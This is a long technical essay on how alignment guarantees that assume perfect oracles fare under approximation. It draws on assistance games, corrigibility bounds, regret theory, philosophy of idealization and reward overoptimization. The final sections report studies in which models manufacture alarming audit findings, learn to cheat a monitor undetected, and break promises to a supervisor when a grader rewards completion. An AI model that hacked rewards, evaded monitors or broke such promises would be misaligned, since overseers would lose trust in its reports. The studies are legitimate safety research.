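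Computation is another obstacle. The version of the algorithm in Plaut and colleagues' first paper runs Hedge on a finite list of policies that stands in for the whole class, and in the example this list could contain about 10^74 policies. A fast optimization oracle might avoid the list, but its errors would then also enter the bound.

### Assistance games and approximate planning

Other guarantees assume that the agent can plan perfectly. In an assistance game, a person and an AI assistant act in the same environment and share a reward, but only the person knows what it is. The assistant has to work out the person's goal from what they do. In theory, an optimal assistant asks questions when it is unsure and gains nothing by deceiving the person, because its reward depends on the true goal and not on the person's approval.

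Even when the person's behaviour follows a known rule, finding the optimal assistant means solving a partially observable Markov decision process, in which each action affects both the world and what the assistant will learn later. This is computationally intractable in general. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, tested an approximate solution in a version of the video game Minecraft, where the assistant helps to build a house without seeing the plan, and there are more than 10^400 possible houses.

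AssistanceZero uses a neural network to predict the person's goal and next action. A tree search then uses these predictions to simulate the results of different actions. The table compares it with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm that learns from reward without planning ahead. A model trained to imitate people stood in for the person.

| Assistant | House completed | Human building actions | Share of house built by assistant |
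|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO, basic version | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO, best version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

Basic PPO had the same objective as AssistanceZero but learned to build almost nothing, because its early attempts were usually wrong. Laidlaw and colleagues improved it partly by rewarding the assistant only for its own actions. They warn that this is no longer an assistance game and could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by keeping the person from acting. An engineer who changes the objective to help a weak optimizer can lose the guarantee without noticing.

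The result also depends on the model of the person. Models that assumed nearly optimal behaviour finished more than 95% of a house in five minutes, while real people finished 42%. The best assistants were trained with models that combined imitation and planning, and these models finished about as much as people did. Real people gave AssistanceZero an average helpfulness rating of 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human helper.

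This is good evidence that approximate planning can produce a useful assistant, but much weaker evidence that such an assistant is safe. A misplaced block takes one action to remove, and the study did not test for deception. We also don't know how close AssistanceZero came to the optimal assistant, because nobody can compute the optimal assistant for this game. This matters because even an assistant within 5% of the optimum can deceive the person whenever doing so lowers the reward by less than 5%.

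### A corrigibility guarantee with error terms

One way to deal with approximate planning is to penalise every kind of misbehaviour by more than the planner's likely error. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) does this for corrigibility, the property of accepting correction and shutdown. Nayebi had argued that aligning AI with all human values is too demanding, and the paper proposes a small set of safety values instead.

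In the simplest version, an assistant can act, wait for a person's approval, or shut itself down. It maximizes a weighted sum of five terms: deference to the person, access to the off switch, truthfulness, low impact and task reward. The weights w₁ to w₅ decrease in that order. Let B be the largest possible size of the task reward, and c the smallest penalty for an action that has an impact. Three margins then measure the least that each failure costs the assistant:

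- Acting without approval or shutting itself down: Δ₁ = 2w₁ − 2w₃ − w₄ − 2Bw₅
- Lying: Δ₂ = 2w₃ − w₄ − 2Bw₅
- Having an impact: Δ₃ = cw₄ − 2Bw₅

If a failure costs at least Δ, a planner within ε of the optimum can commit it with a probability of at most ε/Δ. Adding the three failures, and allowing for errors in the learned terms, gives

P(failure) ≤ (1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃)(ε_plan + 4ε_model).

Suppose B and c are 1 and the weights are 40, 30, 20, 10 and 1. The margins are then 28, 28 and 8, and the first bracket is about 0.196. If both errors are 0.01, the chance of failure is at most 0.196 × 0.05, or about 1%.

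However, ε_model is the largest error in the weighted sum, and the weights add up to 101. Guaranteeing an ε_model of 0.01 requires each term to be accurate to about 0.0001. If each is accurate only to 0.01, the bound rises to about 80%. Scaling up the weights doesn't help, because the errors grow by the same factor as the margins.

The truthfulness term causes a more serious problem because it is either 1 or −1. Mistaking a single lie for the truth changes the sum by 40, which makes the bound vacuous. The paper's abstract describes terms with a small mean-squared error, but the theorem requires a limit on the worst error over every possible history. The bounds for value iteration have the same weakness.

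The bound also covers only one round. Nayebi's theorem for longer runs discounts future rewards by a factor γ per round, and its bound includes a factor that grows roughly as (1/γ)^T, where T is the number of rounds. The theorem also requires each margin to exceed 2Sγ/(1 − γ), where S is w₁ + w₂ + w₃ + w₄ + Bw₅. No choice of weights can make the smallest margin more than a fifth of S, so γ must be below 1/11. With γ = 0.09, the extra factor in the bound is about 2.8 billion after 10 rounds.

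Nayebi points out that the safety terms test one step at a time, so satisfying them doesn't require looking ahead. An agent that really treated each round separately could use the simpler bound every time, but a 1% risk per round still allows a failure within about 100 rounds.

An assistant can also meet the corrigibility conditions and still leave people worse off on average, as Nayebi proves. To guarantee a benefit, the theorem assumes a vigilant overseer who stops the assistant whenever the available information suggests that acting would be worse than shutting down, so human judgement is again the oracle.

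### Are regret bounds the right goal?

Regret bounds are central to Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda, which aims at a mathematical theory of intelligent agents. An agent whose decisions are best on average over its prior beliefs may still do badly in the actual world. A regret bound applies to every environment in a stated class, so we don't need to know which one is real. Kosoy also wants the bound to count losses from the start, and to improve as the agent gives more weight to the distant future. An agent that ruins its prospects and then acts as well as it still can would fail this test, although it could count as asymptotically optimal.

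Kosoy showed in 2019 that such guarantees are possible with a human adviser. As Plaut and colleagues describe the result, the adviser must take only safe actions and must have some chance of taking the best one. The agent can then approach optimal reward, even if the adviser performs poorly. This is stronger than Plaut and colleagues' own result, which guarantees only that the agent matches its mentor, but Kosoy's result assumes a finite number of states and possible environments.

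Kosoy accepts that regret bounds have limits even without irreversible mistakes. If an agent must guess a 40-digit binary password to get any reward, it needs about a trillion attempts in the worst case, even though the environment's rules are very simple. Ordinary regret bounds also cover only what the agent observes. If people care about something the agent can't observe, such as how many people elsewhere have malaria, the theory needs a different kind of reward.

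Critics in online discussions have objected that an adviser who acts sensibly alone may not know what to do halfway through an AI's plan to build a nuclear reactor. Kosoy suggested that the adviser keep a diary of their reasoning. The AI would learn to do the same, and since the adviser would not build a reactor without an explanation, neither would the AI. One critic replied that this amounts to requiring the AI to be transparent. Kosoy agreed in part, but argued that transparency would then follow from the learning method instead of needing a separate technique. The idea was informal and unproven at the time.

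The deepest disagreement is about irreversible mistakes. No algorithm can handle every environment, so Kosoy looks for assumptions that explain why ours is manageable. One proposal is that people can usually learn enough to recognize a danger before they face it. A critic objected that people avoid nuclear war by thinking about it rather than by trial and error. The critic also worried about learning algorithms that test each hypothesis in proportion to its probability. If such an algorithm assigned a 5% probability to nuclear war being beneficial, it might have a 5% chance of starting one in each learning period, or more than 50% over 14 periods.

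Kosoy replied that learning, in this sense, covers any way of coping with an unknown environment, including careful thought, and that a good algorithm could reject the dangerous hypothesis without testing it. Kosoy seems right that some assumption is unavoidable, because careful thought can't solve Heaven or Hell either. But the critic is right that an algorithm that is safe only in manageable environments may not be safe in ours. The regret bound can't show whether it would be, because the class of environments is one of the bound's assumptions.

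## Deciding what an idealized model tells us about the real system

A model can contain false assumptions and still be useful. Astronomers treat the Earth as a point when they calculate its orbit, and economists treat buyers as perfectly informed. Philosophers of science call these deliberate distortions idealizations. In *Three Kinds of Idealization* (2007), Michael Weisberg observed that philosophers increasingly recognized the importance of idealization but showed little sign of agreeing on what justifies it. A perfect oracle is also an idealization, so this disagreement affects what a developer can conclude from the theorems in the previous sections.

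### A theorem for comparing the accounts

Suppose a learner predicts a sequence of zeros and ones by stating a probability for each next digit. If it gave probability p to the digit that appears, its loss is log₂(1/p) bits. The loss is 0 for a prediction that was certain and right, and 1 for a prediction of 50%. The learner has a list of predictors, and each predictor i has a starting weight w(i). In every round, an oracle raises the weights of predictors that have done well, then returns the weighted average of all the predictors' probabilities.

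*Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) proves in one line that the learner's regret against predictor i is at most log₂(1/w(i)) on any sequence. The probability the average assigns to a whole sequence is a weighted sum of all the predictors' probabilities, so it is at least w(i) times predictor i's probability. Taking logarithms turns this factor into a difference in loss. With 2^100 equally weighted predictors, the regret never exceeds 100 bits.

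As with Hedge, 2^100 weights are too many for any computer, so a real learner needs an approximation. Suppose the approximation always gives the digit that appears at least 1 − ε times its exact probability. Each round then adds at most log₂(1/(1 − ε)) to the loss, and after T rounds

regret ≤ log₂(1/w(i)) + T · log₂(1/(1 − ε)).

For ε = 0.01, the second term is 0.0145 bits per round, or about 14,500 bits over a million rounds.

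### What kind of idealization is an exact oracle?

In 1985 Ernan McMullin described what he called Galilean idealization, in which scientists simplify a problem to make it manageable and add the complications back later. His main example is Niels Bohr's 1913 model of the hydrogen atom, which *De-Idealizing De-Idealization* (Luo and Chua, 2026) discusses at length. Bohr ignored relativity and assumed that the nucleus doesn't move, yet his model predicted a measured constant of the hydrogen spectrum to three figures. Arnold Sommerfeld later added relativity, which accounted for finer details of the spectrum. At speeds far below that of light, Sommerfeld's version reduces to Bohr's. As *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality* explains, McMullin's condition is that scientists can, at least in principle, replace the idealization as their field progresses.

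Weisberg distinguishes Galilean idealization from two other kinds. A minimalist model contains only the core causes of a phenomenon, and modelers may not plan to add the rest. In multiple-models idealization, scientists keep several incompatible models because each is good for something different. Elliott-Graves and Weisberg (2014) argue in *Idealization* that each kind has its own justification.

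An exact oracle is a Galilean idealization when theorists assume it to make a proof manageable. The assumption is then justified by the expectation that someone will later add the oracle's error back into the analysis, as in the inequality above. For many oracle theorems, nobody has done this yet.

An oracle is a minimalist idealization when theorists use it to find out where the difficulty of a problem lies. For example, Golowich and colleagues gave an agent a regression oracle to see how hard exploration remains. We can learn about exploration from this result without removing the oracle. But we can't use it to predict how a deployed agent will perform, because regression error may be one of the main reasons that agent fails.

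The successive theories of debate are closer to Galilean idealization than to multiple-models idealization, because researchers mostly developed the later theories to remove unrealistic assumptions from the earlier ones. The theories do resemble multiple models in that they make different assumptions about the judge and the debaters.

Mäki (2020), in *Puzzled by Idealizations and Understanding Their Functions*, treats minimal modelling as a function that an idealization can serve, rather than as a kind of idealization. It also helps to ask what a theorist who makes an idealizing assumption is really claiming. Mäki's example is an economic model of a country without foreign trade. Applied to an oracle with zero error, Mäki's four possible claims are:

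- **Negligibility:** the real oracle's error is too small to matter for the present purpose.
- **Applicability:** the theorem is meant for systems whose oracle is exact or nearly exact.
- **Tractability:** the assumption makes the mathematics easier.
- **Early step:** a later version of the theorem will drop the assumption.

All four can be true even though no real oracle is perfect, but only the first two support a conclusion about a deployed system. The error is negligible if ε is one millionth, since a million rounds then add about 1.4 bits to a bound of 100, but not if ε is 1%. With a list of 1,000 predictors, a computer can calculate the average directly, so the theorem applies apart from rounding errors. If theorists can defend their oracle only on grounds of tractability, the theorem may still be good mathematics, but developers have no reason yet to expect its conclusion to hold for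 their system.

### Approximation and idealization

Norton (2012), in *Approximation and Idealization*, distinguishes the two terms. An approximation is an inexact description of the real system. An idealization is a second system, often fictional, some of whose properties describe the real system inexactly.

Consider a body that falls from rest through thin air. If g is the acceleration due to gravity and k measures the air's resistance, its speed after time t is

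v(t) = gt − gkt²/2 + gk²t³/6 − …

If we keep only the first term of the series for the speed of a body falling with drag, we get an approximation, v = gt. If we instead describe a body falling in a vacuum, whose speed is exactly gt, we introduce an idealization. With a drag coefficient of k = 0.01 per second, gt is 1% higher than the real body's speed after two seconds and 58% higher after 100 seconds, so an idealization that is good at first can become a poor guide later.

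An idealization always yields an approximation, because we can keep the description and drop the fictional system. But some approximations do not yield an idealization, as Norton illustrates with shapes that grow longer without limit.

The first is a capsule, a cylinder of radius 1 and length a with a half-sphere at each end. Its ratio of surface area to volume is (2πa + 4π)/(πa + 4π/3), which approaches 2 as a grows. The limiting shape, an infinite cylinder, also has a ratio of 2, so it is a good idealization of a long capsule.

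The second is a sphere of radius 1 stretched in one direction into an ellipsoid. As the ellipsoid lengthens, its ratio approaches 3π/4, or about 2.36. The limiting shape is the same infinite cylinder, whose ratio is still 2, so the cylinder lacks the property that the long ellipsoids approach. The ratios differ because an ellipsoid tapers however long it is. Its middle looks more and more like a cylinder, but halfway from the center to the tip its radius is always about 0.87.

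Physical systems can behave in the same way. A finite chain of masses joined by springs is deterministic and conserves energy, but an infinite chain can start moving without any cause. When the finite and infinite systems behave differently, physicists change the infinite one to match. In Norton's view, the finite systems determine which properties the infinite one should have.

For an oracle theorem, the real systems are learners with some oracle error, and the limiting system is the ideal learner, which has none. The test is whether the real learners' behaviour approaches the ideal learner's as the error tends to zero. The table shows the result for the mixture of 2^100 predictors, assuming the oracle makes its worst permitted errors.

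| Property | Real learners as ε tends to 0 | Ideal learner | Do they agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total regret over a million rounds | At most 100 bits in the limit | At most 100 bits | Yes |
| Average regret per round in an endless run | At most 0 in the limit | At most 0 | Yes |
| Total regret in an endless run | Can be infinite for every ε above 0 | At most 100 bits | No |

The last row resembles the ellipsoid. In any fixed round, a smaller error brings the real learner closer to the ideal one. But reducing the error only delays the loss of a bit, which can happen after 69 rounds with an error of 1% and after 693 with an error of 0.1%.

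The result also depends on how one measures the error. Suppose the oracle's probability can differ from the exact one by up to 0.01, and the exact probability of a 1 is 0.005. The oracle may then return 0, in which case the first 1 that appears makes the loss infinite. The same can happen with any permitted difference above zero if the event is rare enough. A small error can also cause a large failure in Thompson sampling when the posterior is overconfident.

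A small change in loss can also accompany a large change in behaviour. Suppose two policies have the same loss, and the ideal oracle breaks the tie by returning the first. A real oracle with an error of a billionth may return the second. The loss barely changes, but if the second policy does some harm that the loss doesn't measure, the real system is much worse than the ideal one. A developer should therefore apply the test to the property that matters for safety.

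Norton argues that even a successful idealization of this kind is dispensable, because the limits of the real systems' properties are enough without it. For the mixture theorem, a developer needs the inequality containing ε, and the perfect learner adds nothing to it. Even if an idealization passes the test, some steps towards the ideal may not help, as economists know from the theory of the second best.

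### Neth's dilemma

Solomonoff prediction is a case where the ideal has an attractive property that none of its practical versions share. Ray Solomonoff proposed it in 1964 as a way to predict any sequence without knowing in advance what kind of pattern to expect. It gives a string b the prior weight

Σ 2^(−ℓ),

where the sum runs over all the minimal programs whose output begins with b, and ℓ is the length of each program in binary digits. A 10-digit program therefore counts about 1,000 times as much as a 20-digit one. Solomonoff's central result, as Hutter (2005) describes it in *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence*, is that the predictions rapidly approach the true probabilities whenever a computer could calculate those.

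*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth 2022) starts from two familiar objections. The first is that a program's length depends on the programming language. After a long row of zeros, a prior based on an ordinary language may favour another zero, while one based on a strange language may favour a one. The second is that no computer can calculate any of these priors.

Defenders reply to the first objection that one language can simulate another with a program of fixed length, so priors based on different languages agree on which events have zero probability. A theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins then implies that, with probability 1, the priors' predictions converge as evidence accumulates. Defenders reply to the second objection that a computer can approximate the prior by spending a limited time searching for short programs.

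Neth argues that these replies don't work together, because computable approximations need not converge with one another. The argument uses a construction by the philosopher Hilary Putnam, which works against any computable predictor:

1. Start the sequence with a 0.
2. Ask the predictor for the probability that the next digit is 1.
3. If the answer is below one half, make the next digit 1. Otherwise, make it 0.
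4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 forever.

A computer can follow these steps, so the sequence is computable. After the first digit, the computable predictor never gives more than 50% probability to the digit that comes next, so it loses at least one bit every round, which adds up to at least about a million bits after a million rounds. If a program of 1,000 digits can produce the sequence, the ideal predictor loses at most about 1,000 bits in total, however long the sequence continues.

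Different predictors fail on different sequences. Neth describes one predictor that always gives 50% and another that assigns probability 1 to an endless row of zeros. If the sequence is all zeros, their predictions will always differ. Sterkenburg points out that any computable predictor counts as an approximation to Solomonoff prediction for some choice of language and computing limit, so these two count even though they may not look much like it.

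Neth also cites a theorem by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart. If one prior gives some probability to an event that another rules out, the first must also give some probability to the two moving towards maximal disagreement as they are updated on the same evidence. The choice of language can therefore matter forever for real predictors, even though it would eventually stop mattering for ideal ones.

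One could accept only approximations that agree on which sequences are possible. Neth replies that they would then all rule out some of the same computable sequences in advance, whereas Solomonoff prediction was meant to rule out none. Another objection is that someone could hold the ideal prior as their actual beliefs and use the approximation only to report them. Neth doubts that a physical agent can hold a prior that no computer can calculate. This reply seems right for a deployed system, because its actions depend on the numbers it calculates.

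By Norton's test, Solomonoff prediction has the same defect as the ellipsoid. For any given string, enough computing brings the approximation close to the ideal prediction. But the ideal predictor learns every computable sequence, and no computable approximation does. A longer computation can also give a prediction further from the ideal than a shorter one does, as Sterkenburg explains.

Ordinary data would rarely contain Putnam's sequence, because the sequence depends on the details of one predictor. Neth's argument therefore doesn't show that approximations predict badly in practice. However, anyone with a copy of the predictor can generate the sequence, so the weakness is more serious if a system faces attackers.

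A less ambitious idealized model can avoid the problem. If the list of predictors is short enough for the real learner to average their predictions exactly, the mixture theorem holds for that learner against every predictor on the list. Sterkenburg likewise recommends carefully examining a learning method's assumptions instead of trying to approximate a method that makes none.

### Removing one false assumption at a time

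McMullin's approach assumes that scientists can remove a false assumption and see what changes. Rice (2019), in *Models Don't Decompose That Way*, argues that they often can't. Many philosophers credit a model's success to its accurate parts and defend the inaccurate parts on the grounds that they distort only irrelevant features. According to Rice, this defence requires that the model can be divided into accurate and inaccurate parts, that the real system can be divided into relevant and irrelevant parts, and that the model's accurate parts match the system's relevant ones.

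Rice's first example is the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas. The statistical theory behind it assumes that molecules exert no forces on one another and that their velocities are independent. Physicists need these assumptions to apply the central limit theorem, which gives the distribution of velocities. If they remove the assumptions, the derivation fails, and no smaller, accurate model remains.

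Rice also discusses the Hardy–Weinberg model in genetics. If two variants of a gene have shares p and q in a population, the model predicts that the three possible pairs will have shares p², 2pq and q². For p = 0.6, these are 36%, 48% and 16% in every later generation. The model assumes an infinite population, random mating and no natural selection, but population size, mating patterns and selection all affect how real populations evolve.

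Rice concludes that many models are "holistic distortions", which misrepresent most of a system at once. These models are justified because they let scientists use mathematical techniques that reveal how an outcome depends on certain features. The same dependence can hold in the real system, even if for different reasons.

The oracle's error can be separated from the rest of the mixture theorem because it is its own term in the bound. Other guarantees fit Rice's description better. In Kulesza and Pereira's example with three linked items, replacing exact inference with an approximation also changed what the model could learn, so the realizability assumption failed along with the assumption of an exact oracle.

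The formula that splits a system's total shortfall into proved regret, oracle error, modelling error and unmeasured harm has a similar limitation. The parts always add up to the total, but reducing oracle error can change the other parts. For example, a stronger optimizer may find more ways to exploit a flawed reward. Developers therefore can't assume that reducing one part reduces the total.

Rice's view suggests a different way to use an oracle theorem. The mixture theorem implies that doubling the number of predictors raises the regret bound by only one bit. Developers can check whether their own learner shows a similar pattern as they add predictors. If it does, the theorem has helped them understand the learner, even if the learner's oracle is far from exact.

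Knuuttila and Morgan (2019), in *Deidealization*, question whether idealization can be reversed. As Luo and Chua describe their argument, scientists often start with a simple model and add details later, so there is no fuller version to return to. Researchers developed oracle theorems this way too. They did not begin with an accurate theory of how gradient descent trains a large network and then simplify it to an exact optimizer. Writing ε into a bound is therefore only part of the work, because someone still has to measure ε for the real optimizer.

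### De-idealization without full reversal

Luo and Chua agree that scientists can't return to a complete description of the world, because they have never had one, but they still think idealizations need checking. On their account, a model has some justification if it is close, in the respects that matter for its purpose, to something more realistic, which can be another idealized model. They describe three ways to establish this closeness.

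The first is intra-model de-idealization, which varies a parameter within one family of models. Here the ideal gas law is their example of success. The van der Waals equation,

(P + an²/V²)(V − nb) = nRT,

adds a term for the forces between molecules and another for their size, and it turns into the ideal gas law when a and b are zero. For a mole of nitrogen at room temperature, the pressures from the two equations differ by less than 0.1% at a volume of 24.8 litres and by about 8% at 0.1 litres.

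Rice therefore draws nearly the opposite conclusion to Luo and Chua from the same gas law. Both can be right, because they ask different questions. The van der Waals equation shows when the ideal gas law's predictions are accurate, but it doesn't pick out an accurate part of the ideal model. A developer may need only accurate predictions to forecast a system's loss, but may need more to explain why the system behaves safely.

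The inequality with ε lets us estimate when the mixture theorem's ideal bound is a good approximation, as the van der Waals equation does for the ideal gas law. If ε is 1%, the error term exceeds the original 100 bits after about 6,900 rounds, so the ideal bound is a reasonable guide only for much shorter runs.

When no suitable parameter exists or the limit is discontinuous, researchers can use the second method, inter-model de-idealization, and look for the same feature in a different, more realistic family of models. Early models of black holes assumed perfect symmetry, and physicists suspected that the singularities inside them were artefacts of this assumption. Roger Penrose and Stephen Hawking later proved that singularities arise under much more general conditions. The equivalent for the mixture theorem would be a similar regret bound for a practical learner, such as a trained neural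 network, proved without assuming an exact average.

The third method, measurement de-idealization, compares a model's predictions with measurements as scientists refine the model. The remaining discrepancies, or residuals, can suggest what to change. Early calculations from Newton's law gave only about half the observed rotation of the Moon's elliptical orbit, but Alexis Clairaut accounted for the rest by carrying the calculation further. Physicists abandoned Bohr's model, however, because discrepancies remained after many refinements.

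Developers could study the mixture learner in the same way by plotting its regret against a good predictor on the list. With an exact oracle, the regret would never rise above 100 bits. A steady rise of 0.0145 bits per round would fit an oracle error of 1%. Since the theorem makes no assumptions about the sequence, a lasting rise must come from the approximation or a programming mistake. If extra computing doesn't reduce the rise, the cause is probably a bias in the approximation.

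McMullin distrusted models whose only support is that they fit the data. Luo and Chua reply with the example of quantum electrodynamics, the theory of how light and matter interact. In 1949 Freeman Dyson used a method of calculation that had no general proof of convergence. The method made successful predictions long before physicists could explain why it worked, and Luo and Chua think those predictions gave it some justification from the start. By the same reasoning, the success of gradient descent is some evidence that it can replace an optimization oracle, even where no theorem explains why.

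But this standard can be too generous. Luo and Chua count a 1964 estimate from the Ising model, a simple model of magnets, as support for using the model to describe fluids near a critical point. The estimate of one exponent was 5.20, while measurements suggested about 4.2 and the rival models predicted 3. The Ising estimate was therefore off by about 1.0 and the rival models by about 1.2, which is weak support by itself, although agreement improved in later work.

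### Comparing several models

Robustness analysis is another way to check an idealization. The biologist Richard Levins argued in 1966 that if several models with different assumptions lead to similar results, the results probably don't depend on the details of any one model. In Weisberg's later version, which Rice describes, scientists also look for a structure that the models share, then ask whether real systems have it.

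The mixture theorem is robust to changes in the sequence, the predictors and their starting weights. The learner's regret stays bounded as long as every weight is positive. But all of these versions assume an exact average, so together they still can't show what happens without one.

This objection applies to much of alignment theory. The theorems about debate with a human oracle differ in many ways, but they all define the right answer by that oracle's judgements, so their agreement can't show that debate corrects mistakes that most people share. Most theorems about preference training assume the Bradley–Terry model. Wang and colleagues' work on von Neumann winners doesn't, so it is a better test of which conclusions depend on that model.

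A simple way to find shared assumptions is to make a table with a row for each theorem and a column for each assumption. If every theorem has the same entry in a column, the theorems don't test that assumption, however many there are. The next step is to look for a theorem, counterexample or experiment that changes the assumption. For follow-the-perturbed-leader, Kakade and colleagues changed the assumption of an exact oracle, and the guarantee failed.

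## Asking whether coming closer to the ideal makes a system safer

Developers who can't build a perfect oracle usually hope that a better approximation will bring more of the promised benefit. Bounds that shrink with the oracle's error support this hope only if the theorem's other assumptions hold. When one fails, moving closer to the ideal can do harm. For example, an asymptotically optimal agent meets a demanding standard of learning but ends up destroyed or incapacitated.

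### The theory of the second best

Economists have studied the general problem since 1956, when Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster published *The General Theory of Second Best*. They proved that if an economy cannot meet one of the conditions that together would make it efficient, meeting all the others is in general no longer the best policy.

Suppose a factory makes a product that costs $20 per unit and causes $30 of pollution damage per unit. Buyers will pay $100 − Q for the Qth unit. The Qth unit therefore adds 50 − Q dollars of net benefit to society, and the total is 50Q − Q²/2, which is highest at 50 units. The factory is a monopoly, and it doesn't pay for its pollution. Competition would remove the first flaw by driving the price down to cost, and a tax of $30 per unit would remove the second.

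| Market | Output | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Monopoly, no tax | 40 | $1,200 |
| Competition, no tax | 80 | $800 |
| Monopoly, tax | 25 | $937.50 |
| Competition, tax | 50 | $1,250 |

Removing both flaws gives the best result, but removing either one alone makes things worse. The monopoly keeps output low to raise its price, which happens to limit the pollution.

The theorem doesn't imply that partial improvements always fail. In 1965 Otto Davis and Andrew Whinston showed that the usual conditions still apply in parts of an economy that don't interact with the broken part. In the example, the two flaws do interact, because the value of competition depends on whether the price includes the cost of the pollution.

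### Why should a limited reasoner try to be more rational?

In *Unsettled Thoughts* (2019), Julia Staffel asks a similar question about people. According to a standard theory, an ideally rational person's degrees of belief obey the laws of probability. No human can manage this for all their beliefs, so Staffel asks why anyone should try to get closer.

Staffel argues that the benefits of ideal rationality come in degrees, if we measure closeness to the ideal in a suitable way. Suppose someone is 70% confident that it will rain and 50% confident that it won't. They would pay 70 cents for a bet that returns $1 if it rains and 50 cents for one that returns $1 if it doesn't. Together the bets cost $1.20 and always return $1, so the person is sure to lose 20 cents. The nearest confidence levels that obey the laws of probability are 60% and 40%.

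| Beliefs (rain, no rain) | Certain loss | Inaccuracy if it rains | Inaccuracy if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70%, 50% | $0.20 | 0.340 | 0.740 |
| 65%, 45% | $0.10 | 0.325 | 0.725 |
| 60%, 40% | $0 | 0.320 | 0.720 |
| 95%, 15% | $0.10 | 0.025 | 1.625 |

Inaccuracy here is the sum of squared distances from the truth. Moving halfway to the nearest rational beliefs halves the certain loss and improves accuracy whatever the weather. The beliefs in the last row also halve the certain loss, but they are far less accurate if the day is dry. Moving closer to the ideal therefore guarantees only the benefit that the distance measures, and other benefits depend on the direction of the change.

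For a loss f that is convex (its graph never bends downwards), we can state a sufficient condition. If x is the current position, x\* the ideal, and λ the fraction of the way moved in a straight line, then

f((1 − λ)x + λx\*) ≤ (1 − λ)f(x) + λf(x\*).

If the ideal has a lower loss than the current position, every step along this line helps. In the factory example, weakening the monopoly by half and charging half the tax would raise the net benefit from $1,200 to about $1,228. Developers who can improve only one part of a system are moving in a different direction, so this result does not apply to them.

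### A stronger optimizer with a flawed reward

In preference training, the optimizer and the reward model are two such parts. Suppose a developer uses best-of-n, which samples n responses from a language model and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. One response in ten is good and scores 1. One in 1,000 is useless but contains a trick that makes the reward model score it 2. The rest are useless and score 0. Averaged over all the language model's responses, before selection, the reward model's error is only 0.002.

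| Responses sampled | Chance of selecting the trick | Chance of selecting a good response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 10% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 64.5% |
| 50 | 4.9% | 94.6% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 36.8% |
| 5,000 | 99.3% | 0.7% |

A perfect optimization oracle would always return the trick. More search helps until n is about 44. After that it mostly finds the reward model's mistakes, although the average score keeps rising.

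Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this effect, called reward overoptimization, in the 2022 paper *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They let a reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for human judgement and called its verdict the "gold" score. They then trained smaller reward models on its preferences and optimized language models against those. The gold score first rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the change in the gold score closely followed

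- d(a − b·d) for best-of-n, and
- d(a − b ln d) for reinforcement learning.

The constants a and b depend on the reward model and the method. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and returns to zero at e times that distance. With a = 1 and b = 0.25, for example, best-of-n peaks at d = 2, or about 147 samples, and loses the whole gain at about 24 million samples. Larger reward models delayed the decline. The exact curves describe small models from 2022, with another model in place of human raters, so they are not reliable for predicting when a current system will peak.

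The same problem still occurs, although the recent evidence is mostly examples rather than curves. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained a model to investigate other models for hidden bad behaviour. When they rewarded the auditor for how concerning its findings looked, or for detecting a planted behaviour, it learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions it hadn't established. They then had a judge compare pairs of investigations, and used targets with nothing to find for half of the training. With this better reward, further optimization became useful again, and the auditor's quality score rose steadily over three passes through the data to 72.7, compared with 68.0 for a much larger model.

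Adding a monitor to the reward can fail in the same way. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* that penalizing the cheating a monitor detects can teach a model to cheat without being detected. They instead confine what the model learns from detected cheating to a separate set of parameters, which they delete after training. This worked in tests on small models with simple monitors.

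### When a model learns what the grader wants

Longer training can also change why a model behaves well. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) define reward-seeking as how much a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what its grader rewards. They studied several stages of one reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3, before any safety training.

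1. They trained two copies of each stage on thousands of synthetic documents, such as news articles and memos. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one coding style while users or OpenAI's leadership preferred the opposite. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences.
2. They gave both copies the same tasks, with no mention of the preferences.
3. They calculated the grader gap, which is how often a copy used a style when its documents said the grader liked it, minus how often the other copy used that style.

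The authorities must conflict for the test to work. In early tests with only one authority, models inferred that the others wanted the same thing, so the researchers could not tell whom a model was trying to please.

Across 14 coding evaluations, the grader gap tended to grow over the run, while gaps between other authorities changed comparatively little. This pattern makes it less likely that later stages simply absorbed the documents better. The researchers also tested honesty with a task in which the model promises a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then can't finish without it.

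| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The belief about the grader therefore multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 at the early stage and by about 68 at the late stage. The method also gave sensible results on models with known tendencies. The grader gap was 86 percentage points for a version of gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat for reward, compared with 33 for the original.

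This is strong evidence that the late model was more sensitive to its grader, but it comes from one run, and the size of the trend varied between evaluations. The effect may not be general. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a course project, repeated the test on Olmo 3, an open model, before and after reinforcement learning and didn't find the effect. The two models differ in too many ways for us to know why the results differed.

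In a summary of *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), Højmark and colleagues argue that even with a perfect grader, a model could misbehave where grading is absent or no longer has any influence. A regret bound measured with the training reward can't reveal this, because a reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one can earn the same reward.

### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

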